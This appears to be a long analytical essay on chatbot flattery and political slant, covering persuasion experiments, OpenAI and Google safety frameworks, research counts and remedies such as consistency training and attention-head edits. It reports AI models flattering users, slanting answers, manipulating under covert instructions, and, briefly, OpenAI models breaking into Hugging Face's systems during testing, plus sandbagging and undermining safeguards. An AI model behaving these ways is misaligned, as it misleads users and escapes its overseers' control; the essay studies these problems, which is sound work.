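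The 8.8% shows how Gemini pursues a goal that somebody gives it, not its natural tendency to manipulate. The covert-goal model had instructions to favour one side and hide that goal, which puts it in the same position as the lobby's chatbot. An undecided voter who asks about a congestion charge gives the model no such goal. To measure the model's natural tendency, Akbulut and colleagues would need another group to ask the same questions of a model with no goal. They would then have to compare that group's opinions with those of people who read balanced material, because one-sided cards shift opinions too.

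The list of tactics also wouldn't cover most of what happened to the voter. The remark that many people in her position will vote no might count as pressure to conform, but writing four paragraphs on costs and one sentence on traffic would not count, because leaving out the other side isn't one of the eight tactics.

Google DeepMind presents the work as research on misuse. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company says that it "simulated misuse" by explicitly telling the AI to manipulate people, and that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Akbulut and colleagues also caution against assuming that results from one country hold in another. Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

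### A small shift in many people or a larger shift in a few

Critics argue that a chatbot's slant has a larger total effect than an influence operation. Whether they are right depends on numbers that can at least be set out.

Suppose a country is about to hold a referendum on congestion charges, and 50 million of its people use the same chatbot. Most of them never ask about the referendum, but 2% do, which is a million people. The chatbot leans slightly against the charge by default. Meanwhile an influence operation reaches 20,000 people with fake residents and moves each of them 5 points towards "no" on a 100-point scale. Then:

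total shift = people reached × average shift towards "no"

The operation's total is 20,000 × 5, or 100,000 points. The chatbot's total depends on how far its slant moves each person who asks, compared with an even-handed answer:

| Average shift from the chatbot's slant | Chatbot's total | Compared with the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 10,000 | One tenth |
| 0.1 points | 100,000 | Equal |
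| 1 point | 1,000,000 | Ten times as large |

The chatbot's effect would equal the operation's if it moved users by a tenth of a point, which is too small a shift for any of the experiments described here to detect. Models that researchers told to persuade moved people by roughly 8 to 11 points, which is a reasonable upper limit for a chatbot without that instruction. The chatbot's effect could therefore be anything from zero to about 100 times the operation's, and no published experiment narrows that range.

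The break-even point also depends on the other assumptions. If 10% of users asked about the referendum instead of 2%, it would fall to 0.02 points. If the operation had a radio station and reached two million people, the break-even point would rise to 10 points, a larger shift than most instructed persuasion achieves. Researchers can estimate an operation's audience, and a chatbot company can count how many people ask about a referendum, but nobody has measured the average shift from uninstructed slant, which determines the result.

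A shift in opinion affects a referendum only if it changes votes. If opinions were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and everyone voted according to which side of 50 they were on, a one-point shift would change 1% of votes. A one-point shift among a million users would then move 10,000 votes to "no", and the influence operation, which shifted 20,000 people by 5 points, would move 1,000. In a referendum with 20 million voters, 10,000 changed votes would lower "yes" by 0.05 percentage points, which could change the outcome only if the result were very close. Real opinions often cluster, so the true number could be higher or lower.

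Flattery adds up differently from slant because it pushes people in the direction they already lean. Suppose 550,000 of the million people who ask already oppose the charge, 450,000 support it, and flattery moves each of them 1 point further in that direction. Most of the million points of movement cancels out, leaving a net shift towards "no" of 100,000 points, no more than the operation achieved. Flattery would barely change the referendum result, but it would make both sides surer of themselves, and a calculation that counts only net shifts would miss that harm. When someone is deciding whether to apologise to a friend, there is no opposing shift to offset the effect of flattery.

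### What laboratory studies cannot show about lasting belief

Nearly all the experiments on flattery and slant measured people's opinions immediately after a single session. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated their quarrels, and Fisher and colleagues' participants gave their final answers, as soon as the chat ended. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people whom models had been told to persuade, and found about two fifths of the effect left after one month in one study and about 15% left after five to ten months in another. The effects of flattery may fade faster, since it gives people no new arguments, or more slowly, since it tells them what they want to keep believing.

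One session also can't show what happens to somebody who asks the same chatbot for advice every week. Suppose each conversation moves her by half a point in the same direction, and part of the accumulated shift fades before the next one. After many weeks, her shift just after a conversation settles at:

lasting shift = shift per conversation ÷ share that fades between conversations

Suppose, as an invented example, that each weekly conversation shifts a user's belief by the same half-point. If 80% of the shift fades each week, it settles at about 0.6 points and hardly accumulates. If 20% fades, it settles at 2.5 points, five times the effect that a one-session experiment would find. That experiment would give the same result in both cases, so it can't show how large the lasting shift will be.

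Experimenters also choose which chatbot their paid participants talk to, whereas ordinary users can return to one that agrees with them, as Cheng and colleagues' participants said they would. Outside the laboratory, voters also hear from neighbours, newspapers and both campaigns, any of which might correct the chatbot or repeat its slant. Ethics committees rightly limit the stakes of experiments. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so theirs risked a small bonus and chose between fictitious food supplements.

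A study of lasting changes in belief would follow real users for months and randomly assign some of them to a less flattering or less slanted version of the same chatbot. Researchers would survey users' opinions outside the chat, so that the results didn't depend on what users chose to tell the model. Independent researchers could run such a study by paying volunteers to use a chatbot the researchers had set up, but only the companies can run one on the products people already use. OpenAI compared versions of its chatbot among real users when it A/B tested the flattering GPT-4o update, but in its published accounts OpenAI doesn't mention measuring what those users came to believe.

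## Whether company safety work overweights misuse

The harms covered by a company's safety rules partly determine whether it studies flattery and slant in its own products. The most important of these rules are frontier safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes the severe risks it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches a threshold. Critics say the frameworks focus on bad actors and miss the harm a model does without one, and that safety research has the same bias. They are mostly right about the frameworks, but the evidence on research is more mixed.

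### Where OpenAI sent persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it did not fit the framework's five criteria. It assigned the subject instead to the Model Spec, to limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and to investigations into misuse. Only the Model Spec could cover the lopsided answer the undecided voter received.

The move mattered because the Preparedness Framework can delay a release. If a model reaches the High threshold in a tracked category, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying it. A group of internal safety leaders reviews those safeguards and advises the company's leadership. OpenAI announced no comparable condition for persuasion.

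OpenAI also did not make persuasion a research category. The same update created these categories for risks that do not yet meet the criteria but for which OpenAI is developing tests. They include sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and undermining safeguards. A model can do either without a malicious user, so OpenAI was not confining the framework to misuse. thezvi reports that OpenAI's own o3 model recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. A chatbot's opinion of its maker's policy is weak evidence, but the suggestion was modest, since it would have committed OpenAI to some research and probably would not have delayed anything.

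OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and helping users make their own decisions. It also revised the list of where risks come from. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the old list was misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions, and the new one is manipulation by third parties, harmful instructions from users or developers, and failures originating with the model itself. A slanted answer to a fair question belongs in the last category. But a written rule does not make a model follow it, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

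### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Persuasion reappears in the new document as "harmful manipulation", alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control over a model.

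OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The campaigner with forty invented residents and the motorists' lobby with its secret system prompt might both qualify. The voter's answer probably would not, because nobody planned it.

For each of the other three risks, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger. For example, a model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk exploratory. It says it estimates the severity and probability of the other risks but is still working out how to assess manipulation. It also says that measures such as monitoring after release may suit manipulation better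 than testing before release.

That makes sense for influence operations, since no test of a model can reveal who will sign up to use it. It makes less sense for slant that comes from training, which is in the model before anyone uses it. OpenAI can look for that slant by asking the model the questions voters ask. Monitoring after release caught the flattery in GPT-4o only after it had reached the public.

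The loss-of-control category does cover a model's own conduct, but mainly conduct far more dramatic than flattery. It includes models that people cannot reliably direct or shut down, and autonomous acts that, if a human did them, "would constitute a crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft". Telling someone that a bad business plan is brilliant is not a crime, so the clause about crimes does not cover it.

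### Why a single-incident test misses diffuse harm

One example of severe harm in OpenAI's second framework is a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. This threshold is much lower than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework, but it is no more likely to cover a harmful chatbot because the harm must come from a single incident.

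Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and in one year its flattery leads one user in a million to give up a necessary medicine and die. That is 500 deaths, ten times OpenAI's figure. But each death is a separate incident:

total harm = sum over all incidents = 500 deaths

harm that the test compares with the threshold = largest single incident = 1 death

If the chatbot had ten times as many users, the total would rise to 5,000, but the largest incident would still be one death. Small losses of money spread over many users also fail to meet the test. A single attack that killed 60 people with a model's help would meet it.

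OpenAI could read its example more broadly, since the word "including" leaves room for other kinds of severe harm. It could also treat a faulty release as the incident, so that all 500 deaths count together, much as a car maker might treat every crash caused by a defective brake as one failure. This works for something like the GPT-4o update, which had a release date and an earlier version to compare it with, but less well for a slant that every version of a model has had since pretraining.

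Someone would also have to notice the 500 extra deaths. At a mortality rate of about 8 per 1,000 people a year, about 4 million of the 500 million users would die anyway, so the extra deaths would add about one for every 8,000. Monitoring deaths could not detect that increase without comparing users of different versions of the chatbot.

### Google's threshold

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, lists harmful manipulation under misuse, next to weapons and cyberattacks. A footnote defines misuse as threat actors using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. The framework's possible remedies include further safety training, monitoring, account moderation, detection of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), user verification, and rewards for people who report flaws. Most of these help against a hostile user, but only the training could change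 how the model answers the voter, and only if Google aimed it at answers like hers.

But the threshold does not mention a threat actor. A model reaches it when its manipulative capabilities are "sufficient to enable it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe additional harm can reasonably be expected. The "it" in the quotation is the model, so a chatbot that talked its own users out of vaccination could meet the threshold even if nobody had misused it. Google would then be choosing from remedies designed largely to stop hostile users.

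Google's wording also handles diffuse harm better than OpenAI's example does. Google asks about expected harm, the sum of every possible harm multiplied by its probability, so 500 expected deaths count the same whether they come from one incident or many. Google counts only the harm added compared with a world without generative AI, so the voter's chatbot added no harm if she would otherwise have read an equally slanted newspaper.

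The threshold measures capability, though. A model that could change people's beliefs dramatically might cross it even if it almost never does so, while one that tilts every answer slightly would not unless the tilt changed beliefs "substantially". Google does consider propensities when it decides which risks belong in the framework, and it lists them among the factors for deciding whether to release a model that might escape human control. For misuse, the factors it lists include how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what rival models can do and how often people have attempted similar misuse. That list does not include how often the model manipulates people unprompted. The covert-goal experiment by Akbulut and colleagues was a step towards measuring this.

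This version of the framework also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Google applies them to weapons and to models that might undermine human control, though it may extend them to other risks. A lower threshold for manipulation would fit the voter's problem better than one written for severe harm.

Google explains its caution by calling research on manipulation as a severe risk "nascent", and its other responsibility practices deal with lesser harms. It also argues that manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, but it uses this argument to decide how heavily to guard the model against theft. That protection doesn't help the voter, who is using the official chatbot.

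### Safety work after the Hugging Face breach

During testing in the summer of 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Since then, OpenAI's announcements have focused less on malicious users and more on misbehaving models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company said on 18 August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. It also said it was adding monitoring throughout development, introducing alignment safeguards earlier and spending more computing power on understanding how its systems reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

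The rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing one to its Astra model on 1 September. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, and none is a new Preparedness Framework. It is therefore unclear whether the new version will cover persuasion again.

The titles of those nine posts give a rough idea of what OpenAI chooses to publicise. They include posts on disrupting "false front" operations, detecting misaligned models, tracking and stopping AI workloads, and the updated Model Spec. None of the titles mentions flattery or political slant, though a system card or the Model Spec may cover either.

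OpenAI has also given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
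- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests of post-trained models.

None of these is mainly about catching malicious users, so the complaint that safety work concerns only bad users no longer describes OpenAI well. But a flattering chatbot may be doing exactly what its developer's training rewarded. Flattery and slant therefore fit neither of the two dangers that now get the most attention, malicious users and models escaping control. Transluce's assignment is the most likely to cover them, if Transluce treats the lack of a test for slant as a gap.

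### Counting research papers

Outsiders have trouble measuring how much companies spend on each danger, and they cannot always tell who works on what. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Because of these difficulties, researchers count publications.

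Critics can most directly use the count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and searched their titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in real use. Each institution got credit only for its share of the authors on a paper, which lowers the totals.

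| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Citations of university papers | Citations of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 1,385 | 548 |
| Hallucinations and factual or coding errors | 28 | 24 | 282 | 971 |
| Sycophancy, persuasion, addictive features and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 198 | 581 |
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 78,858 | 119,845 |

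Strauss and colleagues report that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of the high-risk subjects they searched for, which also included medicine, finance and copyright. The 4% is a share of all company papers on generative AI, only about 16% of which concerned safety or reliability.

The companies published six papers on the subject in five years, which is 0.4% of their output. The universities published 16, also 0.4% of theirs, so if the subject is neglected, academics neglect it about as much. The companies' papers were also cited more, with 581 citations in total, or about 97 each, compared with 12 for each university paper, and a few papers can shape a field when many researchers build on them.

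The table also shows that companies work on harm to beliefs when customers complain about it. They published less than half as many papers as the universities overall, but nearly as many about hallucinations and errors, which occur without a malicious user. Users are annoyed when they catch a chatbot inventing a court case, but Cheng and colleagues found that they tend to rate it more highly when it flatters them.

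Strauss and colleagues go further, claiming that company disclosures concentrate almost exclusively on malicious use. But one of their main examples is an Anthropic report whose subject is malicious uses of Claude, so its focus is expected. They also wrote before Anthropic published its study of distorted beliefs and OpenAI published its estimate of political bias.

A newer count, however, shows that misuse is not the main subject of published safety research. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main venues for technical AI research. More than 2,000 of the roughly 18,000 papers from 2025 concerned safety. The most common subjects were information hazards (mostly false or misleading content) and discrimination. Malicious use came third, with substantially fewer papers.

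But only ten of the 18,000 papers concerned effects on users' thinking and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for work on addiction and on the loss of skills through over-reliance on AI, but did not search separately for sycophancy or political slant. Still, their result suggests that researchers spend much more time on whether an answer is true than on how it affects the reader. The voter's answer would pass most tests of factual accuracy.

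They suggest five reasons for this pattern, while warning that the list relies heavily on their own perception. Companies must obey the law, which already covers discrimination and illegal content. They also want customers to trust their products and feel comfortable using them. Violent or abusive text is visible in a single reply, whereas damage to someone's thinking may appear only over many conversations. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress. Universities tend to follow industry's agenda, because companies have the money, the computing power and much of the talent.

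### What the counts leave out

All these counts depend on which words the researchers searched for. Strauss and colleagues would find a paper on "sycophancy" but could miss one on "political slant" or "even-handed answers". Searching for "persuasion" also returns experiments in which researchers tell a model to persuade people, which are more relevant to misuse than to what a model does by default.

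A count of safety research also depends on how the research is labeled. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers by vocabulary and found that 44.6% used only the terms of safety research, 45.9% used only those of ethics research, and 9.5% used both. Many researchers treat political bias as a question of fairness, so a count restricted to "safety" could leave out their work. The choice of conferences has a similar effect. *Whose Safety?* (2026) assembled 69,290 papers from ten venues, and only 2.5% came from venues devoted to ethics and society.

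The largest omission is alignment research, which studies how to make a model behave as its developers intend. Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' safety research had its greatest influence in alignment and in testing before release, and they criticised this research for studying models in isolation from their users. But the alignment work they describe includes post-training, which gives a model many of its dispositions. A better way to train a reward model may reduce flattery even if the paper never uses the word. It may also increase flattery, and Strauss and colleagues are right that alignment researchers have sometimes overlooked such side effects. Counting papers by topic does not show which effect a method had.

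System cards, the documents in which companies report their tests of a new model, are also hard to count. Strauss and colleagues left them out. Chalkidis and Søgaard included them for seven series of models, among them GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They found that discrimination had been a concern from the start and that attention to cyberattacks and weapons had grown over the last two years of their survey. But they recorded only whether a company discussed a subject, so a company that mentions fairness in one sentence counts the same as one that runs a thousand tests. Anthropic's even-handedness scores for its Claude models are evidence of work on slant, but a search for these topics might miss them.

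Misuse work is probably undercounted as well. Companies have good reason not to publish details of how they stop people from making weapons, and Chalkidis and Søgaard note that academics often lack the data to study malicious use. Much of the work on both problems also never becomes a paper, such as when an investigator closes accounts or an engineer rewrites a rubric so that it stops rewarding agreement.

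### How small a share can be enough

Even an accurate count would not be enough to show that companies do too little work on flattery and slant. That also depends on how much harm each problem causes and how much of it extra work would prevent. A small problem that is easy to fix may need fewer people than a large, difficult one.

Suppose a company has 100 safety staff to divide between misuse and slant, and that the harm they prevent follows a simple rule:

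harm prevented = total harm × staff ÷ (staff + h)

Here h is the number of staff needed to prevent half of the harm. Suppose that h is 50 for misuse, because attackers keep adapting, and 1 for slant, because one person can write a set of test questions and reuse it for every release. The best division then depends on how harmful slant is:

| Harm from slant compared with misuse | Best number of staff on slant | Best number on misuse |
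|---|---|---|
| Equal | 18 | 82 |
| One tenth | 5 | 95 |
| One hundredth | 1 | 99 |

Defenders of putting misuse first can cite the top row, where misuse should get more than four fifths of the staff even though the two problems are equally harmful. Critics can point to the bottom row. Even if slant does a hundredth as much harm as misuse, the first person assigned to it prevents more harm than the hundredth person assigned to misuse, so the company should still assign someone to slant. All these values are invented. If slant were as hard to reduce as misuse, with h at 50 for both, the company should divide its staff equally in the top row and assign nobody to slant in the bottom row.

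OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without a sycophancy test that could have stopped it. Such a test would have taken few resources compared with OpenAI's work on biological weapons, and would hardly have shown up in a count of papers or staff. The critics' best complaint about company safety work is therefore about who or what can block a release. The companies' frameworks show this better than the counts do, and neither OpenAI's two frameworks nor Google's makes a model's everyday flattery or slant a reason to hold it back.

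## Changing dispositions through training and release testing

Developers can improve flattering or slanted models in several ways, without which a rule that held back such models would achieve little. A developer can write down how its model should behave, change what the model learns from, alter its internal components, and test it before release. None of these methods requires knowing who the user is or what she wants, so all of them could in principle affect the answer the undecided voter gets. But the evidence for them is uneven, and most have side effects.

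### Written rules

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which predates the latest reorganisation by a year, prohibits the model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. It lists concealing relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as forms of steering, and the second is almost exactly what happened to the voter. The model should also give each significant view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Four paragraphs on costs and one sentence on traffic would break that rule unless the evidence were equally lopsided. On flattery, the Spec says the model should be a "firm sounding board" willing to disagree. An earlier version, which The Decoder quoted before the GPT-4o update, contrasted this with "a sponge that doles out praise". Anthropic's constitution also calls for balance.

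OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that an operator can override. In one of the Spec's examples, a business tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action, and the approved reply begins with "No". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The motorists' lobby could therefore tell its chatbot to oppose the charge, and the model would be following the rules by obeying. Only the usage policy, a misuse safeguard, would restrict the lobby. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats a promise never to use system messages there to intentionally compromise objectivity. The promise covers deliberate slant but not slant that training produces by accident.

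OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully follow the Spec. The Spec usually describes behaviour OpenAI expects up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind. Training can accidentally teach something the rules prohibit, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently elsewhere.

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade each reply from 1 to 7. They counted a 6 or 7 as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

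These scores can't show whether a model is slanted. The test has only two or three conversations per clause, and a model that breaks a rule on one question in ten would pass three in a row 73% of the time (0.9³). The grader also reads one reply at a time, so it would miss a bias that shows only when someone compares answers. Guo and Wolfe call their test a low-resolution view and say that OpenAI has more detailed tests for particular issues. The Spec still gives critics a published standard to hold the model to.

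### Changing the data and the reward

Deleting flattering examples from the training data would not have reduced flattery in OLMo 3, because Blank and colleagues found no such examples in its preference data. Their label swap is not a practical remedy either, since it rewards the responses of a much weaker model. A developer would have to find better comparisons. Kumar and Chopra cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on synthetic data reduced sycophancy.

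A developer can also choose different raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured a 10.6-point preference for agreement in Anthropic's data. With β at 10 in the reweighting formula, that preference raises how often a model agrees with users from 50% to 89%. The 1.5-point preference in Community Alignment raises it only to 57%.

Another option is to subtract a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer. When raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45, optimisation at β = 10 raises a model's rate of agreement from 50% to 88%, as calculated earlier. A penalty of 0.2 would keep the rate at 50%, and a penalty of 0.4 would cut it to 12%. If these users are all mistaken, the largest penalty looks best.

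But some users are right, and if raters have the same 55 to 45 preference when the user's claim is true, the largest penalty makes the model so contrarian that it rejects true claims 88% of the time. To avoid this, the developer must apply the penalty only when agreement is inappropriate, which requires a grader who knows the answer. Knowing the answer is easy when the question is who wrote a famous poem, but hard when it is about the likely effects of a congestion charge.

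### Measuring slant with paired prompts

When nobody has an agreed answer to grade against, researchers can instead ask a model to do the same task for both sides and compare the results. Anthropic's even-handedness evaluation works this way. A pair about the congestion charge might look like this:

- "Write a short essay arguing that the city should introduce the congestion charge."
- "Write a short essay arguing that the city should reject the congestion charge."

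Suppose the chatbot writes five well-supported paragraphs for the opponent but only two for the supporter, and ends the supporter's essay with a warning about the burden on drivers. Both essays could be accurate, and neither person would have reason to complain. A grader who sees both essays can see that the opponent got more help and marks the pair as uneven. A chatbot passes if it helps both sides with an acceptable request or refuses both when the request is unacceptable.

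The Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's public set of pairs on several models for its May 2026 paper, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored 90%, and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. Anthropic had reported 95% for Opus 4.7 in its election update, though it may have used different questions or a different grader.

The researchers also built a harder test. They drew up 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked each model to present both subjects as good, bad, right and wrong, in five different wordings, which makes 1,000 pairs of answers. AI judges then scored them in two ways:

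- **Sentiment Consistency** compares rhetoric. A judge reads the two answers together and rates the bias as absent, slight or frequent. Its guide lists 38 techniques, such as writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it, or making a point and undercutting it with "but".
- **Helpfulness Consistency** concerns how far the model did what the user asked. A judge reads each answer alone and rates it unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Refusals, heavy caveats and moralising lower the rating.

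The researchers average the ratings and report both as percentages, where higher is better.

In one of their examples, they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Islam and Christianity. On Christianity, it produced a numbered list of harms, from the cover-up of sexual abuse to colonialism, and blamed the religion and its institutions. On Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter critique that blamed governments, extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations. Together the two answers show a double standard, though a reader might defend either one on its own.

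The second measure has a misleading name. The judge rates each answer alone, so a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other scores 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both. The score measures how helpful a model is on political requests, and readers have to compare the results for each side to see whether the help is uneven. The sentiment judge is given both answers, so it should detect a one-sided refusal.

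Neither paired test includes a question like the voter's, because she didn't ask for an argument. Testers could pair her message with one from someone who has heard that congestion charges work well, but that would mainly detect sycophancy. A chatbot that gave both people the same four paragraphs on costs would look consistent.

### How consistency training works

The training method in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* does cover her kind of question. The researchers started with Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and kept about 500 topics with a clear left and right side in Western politics. They used these topics to write about 1,000 training prompts, half for each of two kinds of training, and ran both kinds together on Qwen3-14B, a small open model.

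In helpfulness training, the prompts ask how good or bad something is, and the subjects come from both sides. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 5, and the reward ranges from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct and thoughtful answer.

In sentiment training, the prompt is simply "Tell me about" the topic. Beforehand, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write two reference answers to each prompt, one as a secret left-wing activist and one as a secret right-wing activist, both trying to look neutral. A judge places the model's answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-wing reference) to 5 (like the right-wing one), and the reward is highest at 3. The judge also rates how helpful the answer is, and the training multiplies the two:

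reward = balance × helpfulness

For a question about congestion charges, the possible rewards would include these:

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but noncommittal | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Heavily slanted but substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken | Any | 0 | 0 |

The helpfulness rating keeps a vague answer from scoring as high as a good one when both are balanced. It also means that even a slightly slanted answer scores higher than a balanced one that avoids the subject.

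Training improved Qwen3-14B on both of the Center's measures and on Anthropic's test:

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
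| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

According to the researchers, neither kind of training works on its own. With only sentiment training, the model learns to be uniformly cautious, because hedging and refusing are easy ways to treat both sides alike. With only helpfulness training, it argues whatever the prompt asks for and keeps its uneven rhetoric.

Some commercial models show the first kind of failure. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had the highest Sentiment Consistency of any commercial model the researchers tested, at 48.6%, but its Helpfulness Consistency was only 24.4%. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.7 a system prompt with the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its own website. Its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly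 changed.

The trained Qwen model's lead may be inflated because its helpfulness training prompts ("Tell me how good X is") closely resemble one of the benchmark's five wordings. But it did about as well on the other wordings, and its score on Anthropic's pairs, which use quite different prompts, suggests that it learned something general. The lead is also less certain because AI models did all of the judging. Three other judges also ranked the trained model first on average, but they disagreed about how consistent its rhetoric was, with scores from 45.2% to 59.8%.

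The training also changed things it did not directly target. The researchers used the model's choices between policies to place it on a scale where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Training moved it from −8.1 to −5.0. It also made the model's implied valuations of people's lives more equal. The exchange rates between white people and other racial groups differed from equality by an average factor of about 38 before training and about 3 afterwards. Both changes might be welcome, but they show that training for balanced answers can alter what a model prefers as well as how it writes.

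The reference answers are the weakest point. If the left-wing answer is subtler than the right-wing one, the midpoint between them is slanted, and the model learns that slant as balance. The quality of the pairs depends on which model writes them. In the researchers' tests, 55% of GPT-5.5's pairs were indistinguishable or only faintly different, compared with about 2% of Gemini's. The midpoint can also be wrong where the evidence favours one side. The judge's list of techniques includes false balance, so it can mark such an answer down, but only if it recognises the problem. The topics are American or Western, and the training covers only single replies.

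Political consistency can also weaken a misuse safeguard. The benchmark's helpfulness judge rewards emotional appeals and memorable phrasing when a user asks for a one-sided argument, and the trained model refused none of the requests in Anthropic's test. Such a model would be very useful to the campaigner with forty invented residents, though it would help his opponents just as much.

### Switching off the components that carry agreement

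Researchers can also reduce sycophancy without further training by changing how a model processes text. The best evidence comes from the September 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, who looked for the components that carry a user's opinion to the point where the model forms its answer. They examined attention heads, which move information from one part of a text to another. A language model processes text through a sequence of layers, each with many attention heads.

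The researchers used factual multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly on its own but got wrong once the user endorsed a wrong option. They ran each question in three versions: plain, with the user's wrong opinion, and with the answer letters swapped but no opinion. The third version was a control in which the model's answer letter changed for a good reason. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the plain version into each of the others. If the model went back to its original answer, that head had helped to change it.

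In Llama 3.1 8B, attention heads in the later layers mattered in both comparisons, so they probably retrieve answers in general. A small group in earlier layers mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. The user's opinion began to influence the result around layer 12, while the answer formed from layer 17 onward. This gap helps explain why switching off the early heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement but barely reduced accuracy. In the other two models, the opinion was spread across more heads, so a small edit would have less effect.

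The same heads carried opinions that users expressed in other ways. Of the ten most important heads, eight were also in the top ten when the questions had no answer letters, when the user objected in a second message, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", just four were in the top ten, and other heads suppressed the model's correct answer. An edit that stops a model from adopting the voter's opinion might therefore not stop it from backing down when she expresses doubt.

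Kumar and Chopra found a similar limit using directions, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can add or remove. Removing the direction for users' claims from Qwen3.5 cut its agreement with mistaken users by 41.6 percentage points, but cut its agreement with mistaken "verified" sources by only 10.8 points. In a fifth model, Gemma-4, the direction they found for a source's authority did not reliably control behaviour.

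These edits may have side effects that the experiments were not designed to measure. Some heads that carry a mistaken opinion may also carry a correct one, or a preference the model should respect, such as wanting to rent a home instead of buying one. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the same heads carry preferences in longer conversations. Kumar and Chopra found no loss of general ability after removing the direction for authority, but they used only 300 questions from one benchmark and 200 from another. With 300 questions, chance alone can move a score by about five points, so they could easily have missed a small loss.

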